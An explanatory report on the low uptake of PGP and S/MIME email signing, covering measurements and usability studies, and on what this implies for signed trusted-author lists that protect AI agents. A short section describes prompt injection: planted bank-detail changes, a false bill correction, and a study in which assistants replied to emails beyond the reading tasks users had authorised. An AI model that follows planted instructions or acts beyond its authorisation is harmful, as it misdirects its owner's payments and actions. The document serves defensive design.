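# Why PGP and S/MIME email signing stayed marginal, and what that implies for trusted-author lists for AI agents

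## What an email signature proves and what a trusted-author list is

A digital signature on an email is a value that the sender's software computes from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Two families of tools, PGP and S/MIME, have let people sign their email since the 1990s, but very few people do. In *SoK*, a survey of three decades of attempts to secure email, Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues (2021) found only limited uptake of S/MIME, within enterprises, and reported that experts were abandoning PGP, including its creator, Phil Zimmermann.

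AI agents are programs built on a language model that can read mail and act on it, for instance by sending replies or paying bills. They have trouble telling their owner's instructions from a stranger's. One proposed fix is to use signatures again, and have the agent act only on instructions signed by somebody on a list of trusted authors. Somebody then has to maintain the list, and the people on it have to maintain keys. Whether people would maintain keys for AI agents when they would not for email depends on what went wrong with email signing, because making a key, finding other people's keys and wanting to sign are separate requirements, and any one can go unmet while the others are met.

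### Signing and checking one message

Suppose that Ruth Marsh keeps the accounts at a small supplier, Harrow Paper, and wants to tell a customer: "Invoice 4417 is due on Friday." She first needs a key pair, which her software can make for her. She keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. The rest follows the sequence that Wouters, Huigens and colleagues, in *RFC 9580*, the current standard for PGP, lay down:

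1. Ruth writes the message.
2. Her mail program puts the text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short number, the digest. If "Friday" became "Monday", the digest would come out quite different.
3. The program uses the digest and Ruth's private key to compute the signature.
4. It attaches the signature to the message and sends both.
5. The customer's program receives the message and the signature.
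6. It computes a fresh digest from the text that arrived, and uses Ruth's public key to test whether the signature fits that digest.

RSA, one of the older signing methods, shows why only Ruth can produce the signature while anybody can check it. In a toy example, her public numbers are 33 and 3, and her private number is 7. If the message's digest is 5, Ruth's program raises 5 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 14, as the signature. The customer's program raises 14 to the power 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the digest. If somebody had altered the message so that its digest was 6, the check would have failed. To work out the private number from the public ones, a forger has to factor 33 into 3 times 11, which is easy with a number this small but impractical with one the size of a modern key.

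A match shows that this key signed these exact words. *RFC 8551*, the S/MIME message standard (Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, 2019), lists the benefits as authentication, integrity and non-repudiation, where non-repudiation means that the signer cannot easily deny the message later. But authentication and non-repudiation are of little use until the customer knows whose key it is, which the signature check does not establish. A fraudster can make a key pair in seconds, label it "Ruth Marsh" and produce valid signatures with it. A match also does not make the message true or wise, since Harrow Paper may have billed for paper that never arrived. And it gives Ruth no right to command the customer or the customer's software.

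Even "these exact words" may not include the subject line. Gillmor, Melnikov and Hoeneisen warn in *RFC 9787*, a guide for the makers of mail programs, that many older programs sign only the body of a message and leave out headers such as the subject. Suppose the customer's manager signs the words "Approved, please pay" under the subject "Invoice 4417". Someone who handles the message in transit can change the subject to "Invoice 9920", and the signature still passes.

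Gillmor and colleagues also list nine ways a signature can be invalid, only one of which is failed arithmetic. Five of the other eight are record-keeping problems with the certificate, the signed statement that ties a key to a name or address. The recipient's program may have no copy of the certificate. The certificate may have expired before the signing, or somebody may have revoked it by announcing that nobody should rely on it any longer. It may also name a different sender or come from an authority that the recipient does not accept.

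### PGP and S/MIME

PGP, now standardised as OpenPGP, leaves its users to decide who owns a key. Ruth's program makes the key pair and can certify it with her own key, without any outside body. Anyone who is satisfied that the key is hers can then add their signature to it, and each recipient decides whose signatures to trust. This is called the web of trust. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, described how a sceptical user might require two fully trusted signatures, while a less sceptical one might accept one fully trusted signature or two marginally trusted ones. They also observed that PGP had no official channel for obtaining keys, so people had to collect them "by whatever ad hoc means one can devise".

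In S/MIME, a certificate authority (CA), an outside organisation, vouches for Ruth's key by signing a certificate that ties it to her name or address. The customer's program, which may well have S/MIME built in, looks for a chain of certificates from Ruth's up to an authority it already accepts. *RFC 8550* (2019), the companion standard by Schaad, Ramsdell and Turner, also requires the program to compare the address in the From or Sender line with any address in the certificate. The customer has little to decide but has to trust the CA, and Ruth has to obtain a certificate from it and replace that certificate when it expires.

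### Domain, account and human being

Ordinary email carries some authentication, but it doesn't authenticate people. Suppose Ruth writes from ruth@harrowpaper.example. Clark and colleagues distinguish three things a recipient might want to know about such an address.

The sending domain is the easiest to check. The check shows that the message came from a server allowed to send mail for harrowpaper.example. Under DKIM, the server signs all outgoing mail with a key that belongs to the whole domain and publishes the public half in the internet's directory of names. A second system, SPF, lists the machines that may send mail for the domain. A third, DMARC, requires the domain that passed those checks to match the one in the From line, and lets the domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails. The servers do all of this, so neither Ruth nor her customer has to do anything.

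Harrow Paper's mail provider asked for a password, so it knows that somebody logged in to the "ruth" account, but the customer does not. Clark and colleagues point out that the provider does not tell the recipient how it checked the sender, and that the recipient cannot verify the check.

The last level is the person, Ruth Marsh herself. Mail providers check only domains, because checking people would require a public system of personal keys. A PGP or S/MIME signature is meant to identify the person, or at least the account when the certificate names only an address. The difference matters if a thief gets Ruth's password. The thief's mail would pass the domain checks because it is sent from Harrow Paper's server, but it would lack a signature from a key that exists only on Ruth's own computer.

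### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer has an AI agent that pays its bills. An email that appears to be from Ruth says that Harrow Paper has changed banks and asks the customer to update the account number before paying invoice 4417. A careful human clerk would phone Ruth. The agent has a handicap that the clerk does not. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) explains that a language model processes instructions and data through the same mechanism, and no mark in the text separates them. The owner's "pay our suppliers" and the email's "update the account number" therefore reach the agent as the same kind of input. Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows an outsider's instructions.

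The crudest planted text orders the agent to ignore its previous commands, but subtler versions give no order. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose user wants to split the cost of a team dinner with a colleague. The attacker inserts a false "correction" of the total, so the agent chooses the right tool and the right colleague but transfers the wrong amount.

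A false claim of permission works in a similar way. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested such claims on an email assistant, using 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version the clause asserted some authority, for instance that company rules had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other the clause was neutral, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. Where the user had authorised only reading tasks, such as a summary, the assistant should not have replied to any emails. An assistant running on the open model LLaMA-3.3-70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that asserted authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign-70B, a version of that model with extra training against prompt injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

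The false claim changed the rates by only a few points. The main problem was that the assistants went beyond what the user had asked for, whatever the email said. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for the best current agents. Still, the result is a reason to put the check in ordinary software outside the model, where it does not depend on the model's judgement.

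Filters that look only at the incoming email did no better. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two of them, which scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the two versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing. This is to be expected, because nothing inside an email shows whether the permission it mentions exists. Their wider argument starts from the same point. A request for a travel refund might mention the department head's approval. An agent that believes every such claim will pay fraudsters, and one that rejects them all will turn away colleagues who do have approval. To do better, the agent needs evidence from outside the text, such as a signature from the department head's key.

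### The trusted-author list

To use such evidence, the agent's owner needs a trusted-author list: a record of which keys belong to which authors and what each author may instruct the agent to do. In the customer's list, Ruth's entry could be three lines long:

- Author: Ruth Marsh, accounts, Harrow Paper
- Key: the public key whose fingerprint (a short code computed from the key) begins 7C1E 90B4
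- Permitted actions: submit invoices of up to $2,000, payable to the bank account on file; change delivery dates; until 31 December 2027

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes a hypothetical public registry of agents with limits similar to those on the last line. An entry might allow a particular key to deal in one class of asset, in one market, for up to $10,000 and until a set date.

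With the list in place, software around the agent can check the email about the new bank account before the agent moves any money. If the email has no signature, or has one from a key that is not on the list, the software treats it as information, not as an instruction, however convincing the name attached to the key. If Ruth's own key signed the request, the software still holds it for a person to review, because changing bank details is not one of her permitted actions.

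If a thief steals Ruth's private key, the software will accept the thief's messages as hers. *MemLineage* (2026), a design that checks signatures on an agent's stored memories against a local registry of keys, explicitly excludes stolen keys from the threats it defends against. Ruth's $2,000 limit would contain the damage but not prevent it.

A trusted-author list also doesn't protect the agent from false facts. The agent has to read unsigned mail to do its job, and the trick with the dinner bill contained no instruction for a list to block. The owner could require signatures on the most important facts, such as totals and account numbers, but each requirement means more people need a working key.

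### Validity and authority

Ruth's entry settles two questions that are easy to confuse. Validity is how sure someone is that a public key belongs to the person it names. Authority is what a correctly identified author may tell the agent to do. A customer can be certain that a key is Ruth's and still not want the agent to change the bank details on her instructions.

Blaze and colleagues made this distinction in 1996. A certificate, they wrote, answers the question "who is the holder of this public key?", while a program that has received a signed request has to determine "can we trust this public key for this purpose?" In their account, the program checks the signatures, confirms that the certificates haven't been revoked, finds a path from a certifier it trusts to the key in question, and extracts the signer's name. It then looks up the name in a database of permitted actions and decides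 whether to go ahead. That database is in effect a trusted-author list. Certificates don't help anyone decide what to put in it, and Blaze and colleagues warned that a mistake there can be as dangerous as a mistake about whose key it is.

PGP didn't need the database because its only policy question was who had sent a message. Someone who signs Ruth's key in the web of trust is vouching only that they believe the key is hers, not that she is honest. The person who read the message decided what to do about it, but an agent acting alone has no human reader to make that decision.

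In their system, PolicyMaker, Blaze and colleagues attached permissions directly to keys instead of to names. A firm could let one key sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, and up to $5,000 if a second authorised key countersigned. This removes the step of matching keys to names, where errors can occur, but someone at the firm must still write the rule and update it when the staff changes.

Recent work on agents makes the same distinction. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) presents a model in which permission to deliver a message to an agent does not include the authority to approve a payment or access to the tool that makes one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian likewise distinguish faking the sender of a request from faking the authority behind it. An attacker might forge a quotation from the boss, which fakes the sender, or invent a company policy, which fakes the authority. Checking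 a signature against a known key protects against the forged quotation, but the owner needs an accurate record of who may do what to protect against the invented policy.

That record and the keys go out of date for different reasons. If Ruth's laptop dies and she loses her private key, she makes a new one, and her entry then has the wrong key even though her job hasn't changed. If she moves from accounts to sales, her key still works but her permissions are wrong. PGP users had to keep up with other people's changed keys, and the owner of a trusted-author list also has to keep up with their changed jobs.

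## How much email is signed

The best measurement of signed email comes from a German university, where 2.8% of emails over 27 years carried a PGP or S/MIME signature. Elsewhere the evidence is indirect, mostly counts of published keys and certificates. These figures exclude the far more common DKIM signatures, which mail servers add automatically.

### How there came to be two standards

Work on signed email began in the 1980s. The internet's standards bodies published a first version of Privacy Enhanced Mail (PEM) in 1987 and the final version in 1993. PEM could sign and encrypt email, and it relied on a single hierarchy of certificate authorities (CAs). One root authority would certify policy authorities, each with its own rules for checking identities. The policy authorities would certify the CAs of firms and universities, which would certify individual people.

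Privacy-Enhanced Mail (PEM) used a single root, so every mail program could start from the same place when checking a stranger's certificate. But users could not sign email until an authority above them had joined the hierarchy. Few organisations joined, and PEM never caught on.

Phil Zimmermann released PGP in 1991, two years before the final version of PEM. PGP had no root authority or hierarchy, so two people could start using it immediately. It also became a political cause. Halpin's (2020) history of PGP's standardisation places the release in the first "Crypto Wars", when the US government was trying to restrict the spread of strong encryption. *Encryption for the masses?* (Braun and Oostveen, 2018) recounts how the government classed exports of PGP as unlicensed munitions exports and investigated Zimmermann.

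S/MIME kept PEM's certificates but dropped the single root. Many CAs issue certificates, and the makers of mail programs decide which CAs to accept. *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt* (2025) dates the formal specifications of both S/MIME and OpenPGP to 1998, so people have had two published standards for signing email for more than 25 years.

By the mid-2010s, some of PGP's best-known users had given up on it. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messenger Signal, wrote in 2015 that PGP had run its course. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, complained in 2016 about the work of maintaining long-term keys. Clark and colleagues include his complaint among the statements of PGP's disillusioned advocates.

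PGP had defenders. *OpenPGP really works* (2016) reported that PGP was still in wide use among computer security incident teams, whose ticketing software supports it without extra setup. In *Yes, We Want Cryptographic Protection for Email* (2021), the Sequoia PGP developers conceded that the tools had problems, but pointed out that email is sometimes the only channel two people share. They also contrasted OpenPGP's resources with the $50 million Signal had received.

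People are still working on PGP. Members of the IETF, which now maintains the standard, were discussing new drafts in November 2026. According to pgpkeys.eu's *Keyserver Updates and Roadmap, December 2025* (2025), about half of the public key servers that run a program called Hockeypuck had moved to its new version within a week of the release. This activity shows that PGP has committed maintainers, but not how many people use it, because a few dozen volunteers can keep a standard going whether it has ten thousand users or ten million.

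### One university's email

For a long time, estimates of how many people signed their email were little more than impressions. *The Value of User-Visible Internet Cryptography* (2013) called S/MIME and OpenPGP users a tiny minority "by observation". A 2018 post on the blog *A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude…* looked back over ten years, and its writer still knew few others who regularly signed email.

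In *27 Years and 81 Million Opportunities Later*, Stransky, Wiese and colleagues (2022) analysed 81,612,595 emails belonging to 37,089 users at a large German university. The counts in the right-hand column below are calculated from their percentages.

| Measure | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ever used S/MIME or PGP | 5.46% of users | 2,000 people |
| Signed emails | 2.8% of emails | 2.3 million |
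| Encrypted emails | 0.06% of emails | 49,000 |

Signed emails outnumbered encrypted ones by nearly 50 to 1. This makes sense because a sender needs only their own key to sign a message, but also needs the recipient's key to encrypt it. Encryption figures, which people quote much more often, are therefore a poor guide to how much email is signed.

Clark and colleagues misquote the 0.06% figure as a share of users, when it is a share of emails. The share of users who had ever tried PGP or S/MIME was about 90 times higher.

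However, the 5.46% would include someone who sent one signed test message and never signed again, so the share of regular signers must be lower, perhaps much lower. An agent that ignores unsigned instructions would ignore most instructions from an author who signs only occasionally.

The totals do not show how evenly signing was spread among users. If the 2,000 or so users who had ever used the tools sent all of the signed email, they averaged about 1,100 signed messages each. But 50 people who each signed 20 emails every working day would produce 2.3 million in a little over ten years, leaving almost none for the other 1,950. Most of the signed email could therefore have come from a few busy offices that signed everything by default, rather than from 2,000 people with a habit of signing.

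Users at this university were six times as likely to use S/MIME as PGP, although the public argument about signing has mostly been about PGP. If few people used both, roughly 1,700 used S/MIME and 300 used PGP.

Stransky and colleagues also found that people who used several mail programs signed and encrypted less. This may be because a private key stored on an office computer can't be used on a phone unless the user copies it there. But people with several devices may differ from other users in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that copying keys was the obstacle.

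Stransky and colleagues also found that S/MIME users who had already exchanged certificates encrypted only 3.36% of their emails on average. The researchers conclude that key management causes trouble even for people who have completed the setup.

That may be right, but a sceptic might also suggest that many of these users had nothing they wanted to hide.

S/MIME programs normally attach the sender's certificate to every signed message, so two people can exchange certificates without planning to encrypt anything. The 3.36% figure does not distinguish people who found encryption too awkward from people who did not want it.

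Data from one university are still informative. They record real email, so they don't depend on how people remember or describe their habits, and they cover ordinary staff and students as well as enthusiasts. They show that thousands of people can have access to an email signing standard for decades and hardly use it.

These figures can't be generalized to everyone else, partly because universities give such different advice. Heidelberg University's *Protect email data with an S/MIME certificate* (2022) encourages people to sign, but requires them to apply for a certificate in person with an identity document. The University of Kansas' *Email Encryption & Digital Signatures* suggests that senders might sign only when they know the recipient's program can check the signature. The University of Waterloo's *Email encryption* advises against S/MIME encryption unless the other side strictly requires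 it. Companies that issue certificates centrally may well have higher signing rates than any of these universities. Private accounts probably have lower rates, since most webmail services have no built-in PGP support, according to *Poor Johnny still won't encrypt*.

Pooling 27 years also hides any trend. Hardly anyone could have used S/MIME in the first years, before the 1998 specifications, so the rate in the final years might be well above 2.8%, or signing might have peaked and declined. Newer work has not settled this. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, October 2026), a study of email's resistance to future quantum computers, still uses the 5.46% and 0.06% figures to describe present use.

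Finally, recipients can't always check the signature on a signed email. A blogger complained in *A nearly impenetrable thicket of geekitude…* that mail systems often add company branding or a virus-scan notice to the body of a message, which breaks the signature. The share of emails that reached readers with a working signature was therefore probably somewhat lower than the share that people signed.

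### Four million PGP keys

PGP users can publish their keys on public key servers, so researchers can count keys beyond a single institution. Braun and Oostveen obtained a set of 4,270,992 keys from May 2016. They discarded keys with impossible dates or without a usable email address, which left 4,113,983.

People created between 250,000 and 350,000 of these keys a year from 1997 to 2001. The rate then fell to between 100,000 and 150,000 a year, before rising again in 2013, the year Edward Snowden exposed government surveillance. Braun and Oostveen connect the two peaks with the Crypto Wars and with Snowden. The timing fits, but only 31.2% of the people they later surveyed said they took up PGP in response to government activities, while 71.2% said they wanted to try it out of curiosity.

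The number of keys on the servers, four million, is a poor measure of the number of users. Böck (2015) explains in *A look at the PGP ecosystem through the key server data* that the servers only ever added keys, so keys remained after their owners had lost them, changed jobs or died. To find out how many people were behind the keys, Braun and Oostveen emailed survey invitations to 200,000 of the addresses on them. About 29% of the invitations bounced. Of the people who replied and had used PGP, 24.3% had given it up, and the typical respondent had owned four keys.

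They used this to estimate the number of users. They started with 4.11 million keys and removed 1.2 million for the dead addresses. Dividing the remainder by four keys per person left about 730,000 people, and subtracting the quarter who had quit left about 550,000. That would be about one in 6,000 of the 3.39 billion internet users at the time.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of keys per person. Using the mean of 5.2 instead of the median of four would lower the total to about 420,000. But only 2.6% of eligible invitees completed the survey, and people keen enough to answer may own more keys than most. If the typical owner had two keys, the total would be about 1.1 million. Respondents may also have counted keys they had never published, which would make the estimate too low. An error that makes it too high is also likely, because people who had abandoned PGP had less reason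 to answer a survey about it.

A larger gap is PGP use inside companies. Jon Callas, who helped write the PGP standard, warned in *Size of the PGP userbase?* (2013) that a count of public servers would miss several million people whose employers ran their own PGP servers. He was in a position to know, but he gave no source for the number. If he was right, companies had several times as many PGP users as Braun and Oostveen estimated for the public servers. The 550,000 figure is best read as an estimate of people who chose PGP and published a key themselves.

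Those people were not typical email users. Of the respondents, 94.9% were men, 90.0% lived in Europe or North America, and 58.4% worked in computing or a related industry. The questionnaire was only in English, which probably exaggerated the geographical skew. Even in this group, 84.5% encrypted email with only some of their contacts, and 0.5% with all of them. Outside email, 65.3% used PGP to sign or check data such as software downloads.

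Few keys had any connection to the web of trust. About 600,000 keys (roughly 15% of those in the analysis) had a signature from another key, and about 400,000 (roughly 10%) had signed another key. Braun and Oostveen also give 12% and 8%, which seem to come from dividing by the 4.97 million signatures instead of by the number of keys. Most published keys therefore had no one but the owner vouching for them.

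Later counts are larger because the servers never delete anything. *An Analysis of 5 Million OpenPGP Keys* (Schacht and Kieseberg, 2020) covered about 5 million. A better sign of active interest comes from keys.openpgp.org, a server launched in 2019 that asks owners to confirm their email addresses. It announced in *celebrating 100k* that it had reached 100,000 confirmed addresses after five months. That total leaves out active users who didn't register, but it is still far below 5 million.

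### Thirty-eight million S/MIME certificates

The numbers for S/MIME are much bigger. Öndarö, Kaspereit and colleagues (2025), in *S/MINE*, collected 41,692,142 certificates from 2,879 public address books, where organisations list their members' contact details. Of those certificates, 38,374,783 met the technical requirements for use with S/MIME in a mail program.

The 38 million certificates do not correspond to 38 million people who can sign their email. Certificates expire, most often after three years in this collection, so someone who renewed on time for a decade could account for four of them. Only 22.4 million contained an email address. Some may have been unrelated to email. The *2025-12-03 Minutes of the S/MIME Certificate Working Group* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and software makers, mention a provider whose document-signing certificates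 looked just like S/MIME ones.

Öndarö and colleagues could link only 20% of the certificates, roughly 8 million, to a widely trusted root. They found that many of the others came from CAs that are not publicly trusted. Such a certificate can work well inside the organisation that issued it, where the administrators can set every mail program to accept it. But if Ruth had one, her customer's mail program would not accept her signature until somebody on the customer's side added her CA by hand.

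The collection is also an uncertain measure of signing. Stephen Davidson of the certificate company DigiCert said at the CA/Browser Forum meeting that the sample was large but not necessarily representative. Public address books are most useful for sending encrypted email, because the sender needs the recipient's certificate first. A signer can attach a certificate to the message, so someone who signs every email may not appear in any directory. An organisation can also publish certificates for all its staff even if none of them sign their email.

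## Getting a key and keeping it

Ruth Marsh needs only her own key pair to sign her email, but she has to get it, keep it working for years and have it on every device she writes from. Researchers have tested the first task several times, usually by watching novices for about an hour. There is much less evidence on the other two.

### Setting up PGP

Ruth doesn't need anyone's permission to start using PGP, but she has to do all the work herself:

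1. She tells her program to make a key pair.
2. She chooses a passphrase. The program uses it to encrypt the private key on her disk, so that a thief who copies the file can't sign with it right away.
3. She publishes the public key by uploading it to a key server or emailing it to people.
4. She copies the private key to somewhere other than her laptop.
5. She makes a revocation certificate, the signed announcement that would revoke the key, and puts it away without publishing it.

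Ruth does step 5 while nothing is wrong with the key because she needs the private key to make the announcement. If she waits until she has lost the key or forgotten the passphrase, she can't make the announcement, and her customers' programs will go on accepting the old key.

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, found that PGP 5.0 made managing keys harder than necessary. To prepare a revocation, the user had to back up the keys, revoke the key, make a second backup that included the revocation, and then restore the first backup. Whitten and Tygar expected only experts to manage this. When a user tried to delete a key, the program showed the same prompt whether the key was public, and so easy to download again, or private, and perhaps the only copy. It also displayed advice to keep backups off the main hard drive, but the default place to save them was the main PGP folder.

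Losing a private key harms a signer less than someone who uses encryption. Mail encrypted to the lost key can never be read again, but anyone can still verify old signatures, because that takes only the public key. Ruth could no longer sign with the key her customers know, so she would have to make a new pair and get every customer to accept it. If a thief had the old key, she would also need that revocation certificate.

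### Setting up S/MIME

With S/MIME, Ruth has to apply to a certificate authority (CA). In 2005, getting a free certificate from the CA Thawte meant going through roughly 20 web pages. The process seems to be shorter now. *S/MIME certificate request for email-only* (Patsarasli, 2026), a guide from the Greek CA HARICA, lists seven steps: log in, request a certificate, choose an authorisation method, submit the request, validate the email address, complete the transaction and enrol the certificate. One step may take several pages, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Even for this email-only certificate, the applicant's personal details must match a government identity document letter by letter.

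HARICA charges from €18 a year for an S/MIME certificate. In *How to Get a Free S/MIME Certificate*, Guo found only one free provider, Actalis, whose certificate lasts a year. Actalis also generates the private key. This saves the user a step, but it weakens a signature as evidence of who wrote a message, because the user is not the only party who has held the key.

Publicly trusted CAs follow a common rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest S/MIME Baseline Requirements* (2026). Mozilla incorporates it into its own policy on CAs, as Wilson (2024) explained in *Phasing out Legacy S/MIME Certificates*. How much Ruth has to prove depends on what she wants the certificate to contain:

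- **Her address only.** The CA can email her a random code, and she has 24 hours to respond.
- **Her address and name.** She also has to prove who she is, for example with a passport. If she does this remotely, she has to show the document to a camera in real time.
- **Her address, name and employer.** Harrow Paper can vouch for her name from its own staff records, once the CA has checked the firm.

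A fourth type names an organisation but no person.

Since July 2025, S/MIME certificates have had a maximum lifetime of 825 days, or about two and a quarter years. Before that, some could last 1,185 days. The revisions that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in September and November 2026 left the limit unchanged. DigiCert's *Order a Secure Email for Individual Mailbox certificate* lists options of one year, two years or a custom expiration date within 824 days.

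Over ten years, Ruth would therefore need at least five certificates, or ten if each lasted one year. If she proves control of her address by email, she will usually have to do it again for each certificate, because a CA can't rely on an email check more than 30 days old. The process is easier for her employer, because a CA can reuse a check of the firm's whole domain for up to 398 days. One administrator can then get certificates for new staff without asking each of them to answer an email.

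Automation could remove much of this work for individuals too. In July 2025, the CA/Browser Forum added a mailbox check that software can carry out. If mail programs supported it, Ruth might not have to do anything when her certificate expired.

S/MIME has one clear advantage when a key goes missing. Ruth can ask the CA in writing to revoke her certificate, and the CA must do so within 24 hours. She doesn't need the lost key or a revocation certificate made two years earlier.

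### Twelve volunteers on a political campaign

Whitten and Tygar tested whether ordinary email users could work all this out. They chose PGP 5.0 because its interface was good by the usual standards, with labelled buttons and pull-down menus. Their twelve participants were experienced email users aged 20 to 49, including programmers, administrators, graphic artists and a medical student. Before the test, none could explain the difference between public and private key cryptography.

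Each participant played the coordinator of a political campaign and had to email the candidate's secret itinerary to five colleagues. They had to make a key pair, publish their public key, get their colleagues' public keys, and then sign, encrypt and send the message. They had 90 minutes, the manuals, and some help by email from a researcher posing as the colleagues.

Only four of the twelve managed to send the whole team a correctly signed and encrypted message. Three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Two noticed at once, but the third seemed to believe that the program had encrypted the message automatically.

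The most common mistake was to encrypt with the wrong key. Seven participants used only their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the messages. Another made a key pair for each colleague and none for himself. The idea that one key locks a message and a different key unlocks it is unfamiliar, and PGP's pictures of ordinary keys and padlocks did little to explain it.

Participants did much better at signing than at encrypting. Everyone who could send an encrypted message could also sign one, which seems to mean eleven of the twelve, although the participant who had the five invented colleagues' keys signed with those. Seven people had failed at encryption because they used only their own key, which is the right key for signing. PGP 5.0 also had a button for signing.

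Whitten and Tygar could not tell whether signing meant anything to the participants beyond following the instructions. The quill pen on the button may have misled them, because it suggests a signature without showing that the user's private key produces it. A person could click the button successfully for years without learning that anyone who copied their private key could sign in their name.

Participants had more trouble keeping their keys than using them. One forgot her passphrase during the session and had to make a new key pair. The researchers asked three of the most successful participants to make a backup revocation certificate, and none did. One made a spare key pair and revoked it, apparently thinking that completed the task. Another backed up her keys, revoked the real one, and then wrote that she didn't know what to do next. The third ignored the request because she was busy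 with another problem.

These results are probably better than the participants would have managed at home. Whitten and Tygar describe an "unmotivated user property": people sit down to send email, not to manage their security, so they put off learning about it, assume it's working, or give up if it is too much trouble. In the test, the researchers told the campaign volunteers to sign and encrypt, and gave them an hour and a half to do it. The test shows what people could do when asked, but gives little evidence of how many would have tried otherwise.

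### PGP 9 and Mailvelope

*Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*, presented by Sheng, Broderick and colleagues in 2006, describes a pilot test of PGP 9 with six novices. Some of the older problems had gone. A step-by-step wizard made it easy to create a key pair, and four of the six backed up their keys. Of the other two, one overlooked a checkbox for including the private key, and one never realised that he had to choose "Export" to save a backup.

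None of the six participants managed to sign or encrypt a message. The designers had moved encryption into the background to spare users the trouble, and left signing in a menu that appeared only when the user right-clicked a small icon in the corner of the screen. Participants kept trying the S/MIME buttons in their mail program instead.

The samples are small, but the difference in signing is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 62% to nearly 100% when eleven of twelve people succeed, and 0% to 46% when none of six does. The two groups differed in other ways, and the software around PGP had also changed. Still, both groups had to understand the same facts about keys, and the obvious difference for signing is that one program had a button for it, while in the other the command was hidden.

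Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt*, tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. They recruited ten pairs of friends, all students, and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. One had to send the other encrypted tax information and receive an encrypted confirmation code in return. This was more realistic than earlier tests because neither person was emailing an expert who already had a key.

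One of the ten pairs succeeded, taking the full 45 minutes. One member of that pair already knew about public key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted a message with the sender's own public key, the same mistake users made in 1999. One participant said, "After five minutes, I would have just given up and called." Mailvelope scored 34.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

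The test didn't require anyone to sign, so its results don't measure how often people fail at signing. But one participant made a mistake that would have been much worse for a signer. When his friend couldn't read his message, he exported his private key and sent it to the friend, along with the password that protected it. This defeated the purpose of encrypting, and in real life it would also have let the friend, and anyone else who read that email, sign messages as him from then on. If his key had been on an AI agent's trusted-author list, they could have given the agent instructions too.

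### One person, several devices

Most people now read and write email on more than one device, but the earlier tests took place at a single computer, so they missed the problem of moving a private key between devices. Reuter, Abdelmaksoud and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Usability of End-to-End Encryption in E-Mail Communication* (2021). They asked twelve people, nearly all new to these tools, to send a signed and encrypted message from their own laptops or phones. Each person tried two setups, drawn from PGP, S/MIME and pEp (Pretty Easy Privacy, a PGP-based system that manages keys automatically).

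The table lists the steps a user had to complete before signing. It leaves out finding the recipient's key, which only encryption requires.

| Setup | Steps before signing |
|---|---|
| PGP in Gmail, with FlowCrypt | Install the extension; choose a passphrase |
| PGP in Thunderbird | Install a plugin; switch PGP on; set the account to use it; make or import a key pair |
| PGP on Android, with Maildroid | Install a plugin; make a key pair elsewhere; move it to the phone; import it |
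| S/MIME in Outlook, Thunderbird or Apple Mail on a Mac | Get a certificate; unzip the file; import it |
| S/MIME on an iPhone | Get a certificate; unzip the file on a computer; move it to the phone; switch S/MIME on; import the file |
| S/MIME on Android, with Maildroid | Get a certificate; unzip the file on a computer; install a plugin; move the file to the phone; import it |

Phones caused the most trouble. The iPhone user couldn't unzip the certificate file on his phone, so he unzipped it on a computer and emailed it to himself. He then spent a long time looking for the S/MIME switch, which Apple had put in the phone's general settings instead of the mail program. The Android user who tried S/MIME also had to open the file on a laptop first.

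Emailing the file is convenient but risky, because it leaves a copy of the private key in the user's mailbox, protected only by whatever password the file has. Ruth could avoid this by using a separate key on each device. But then her customers, or the people who maintain their agents' trusted-author lists, would have to keep track of two or three keys instead of one.

Reuter and colleagues caution that their sample is too small for statistics. Some setups had only one tester, and their tables give conflicting counts of how many people tried each program. They also gave hints to anyone who took too long, so the participants who finished might not have done so without help. The software, which included Outlook 2016 and the 2018 version of the iPhone's operating system, is old, and the menus may have improved since.

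Their results also mix signing with encryption. Most of the people who tried S/MIME in Outlook failed to write a secure message because a bug let them encrypt a reply to an encrypted message but not a new message. Nothing in the account suggests that the bug stopped them from signing.

### The interface or the keys

Researchers disagreed about the cause of these failures. Whitten and Tygar blamed the interface. They thought that ordinary good design was not enough for security software, and that designers needed new methods to give users a simple and accurate picture of how it worked. According to Sheng and colleagues, the security researcher Simson Garfinkel argued instead that the trouble came from PGP's underlying system for certifying keys. He later tested an alternative in which the mail program remembers each correspondent's key.

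The main evidence for blaming the keys is that users repeatedly encrypted messages with their own key instead of the recipient's. People made this mistake in PGP 5.0 in 1999 and in Mailvelope in 2015. The *Thinking Aloud Test Report*, an undated Graz University of Technology test of the Enigmail plugin, describes a participant who did the same. Everyone in that test installed Enigmail without difficulty, and most found its buttons convenient, but they didn't understand how encryption works, and better buttons would not have taught them.

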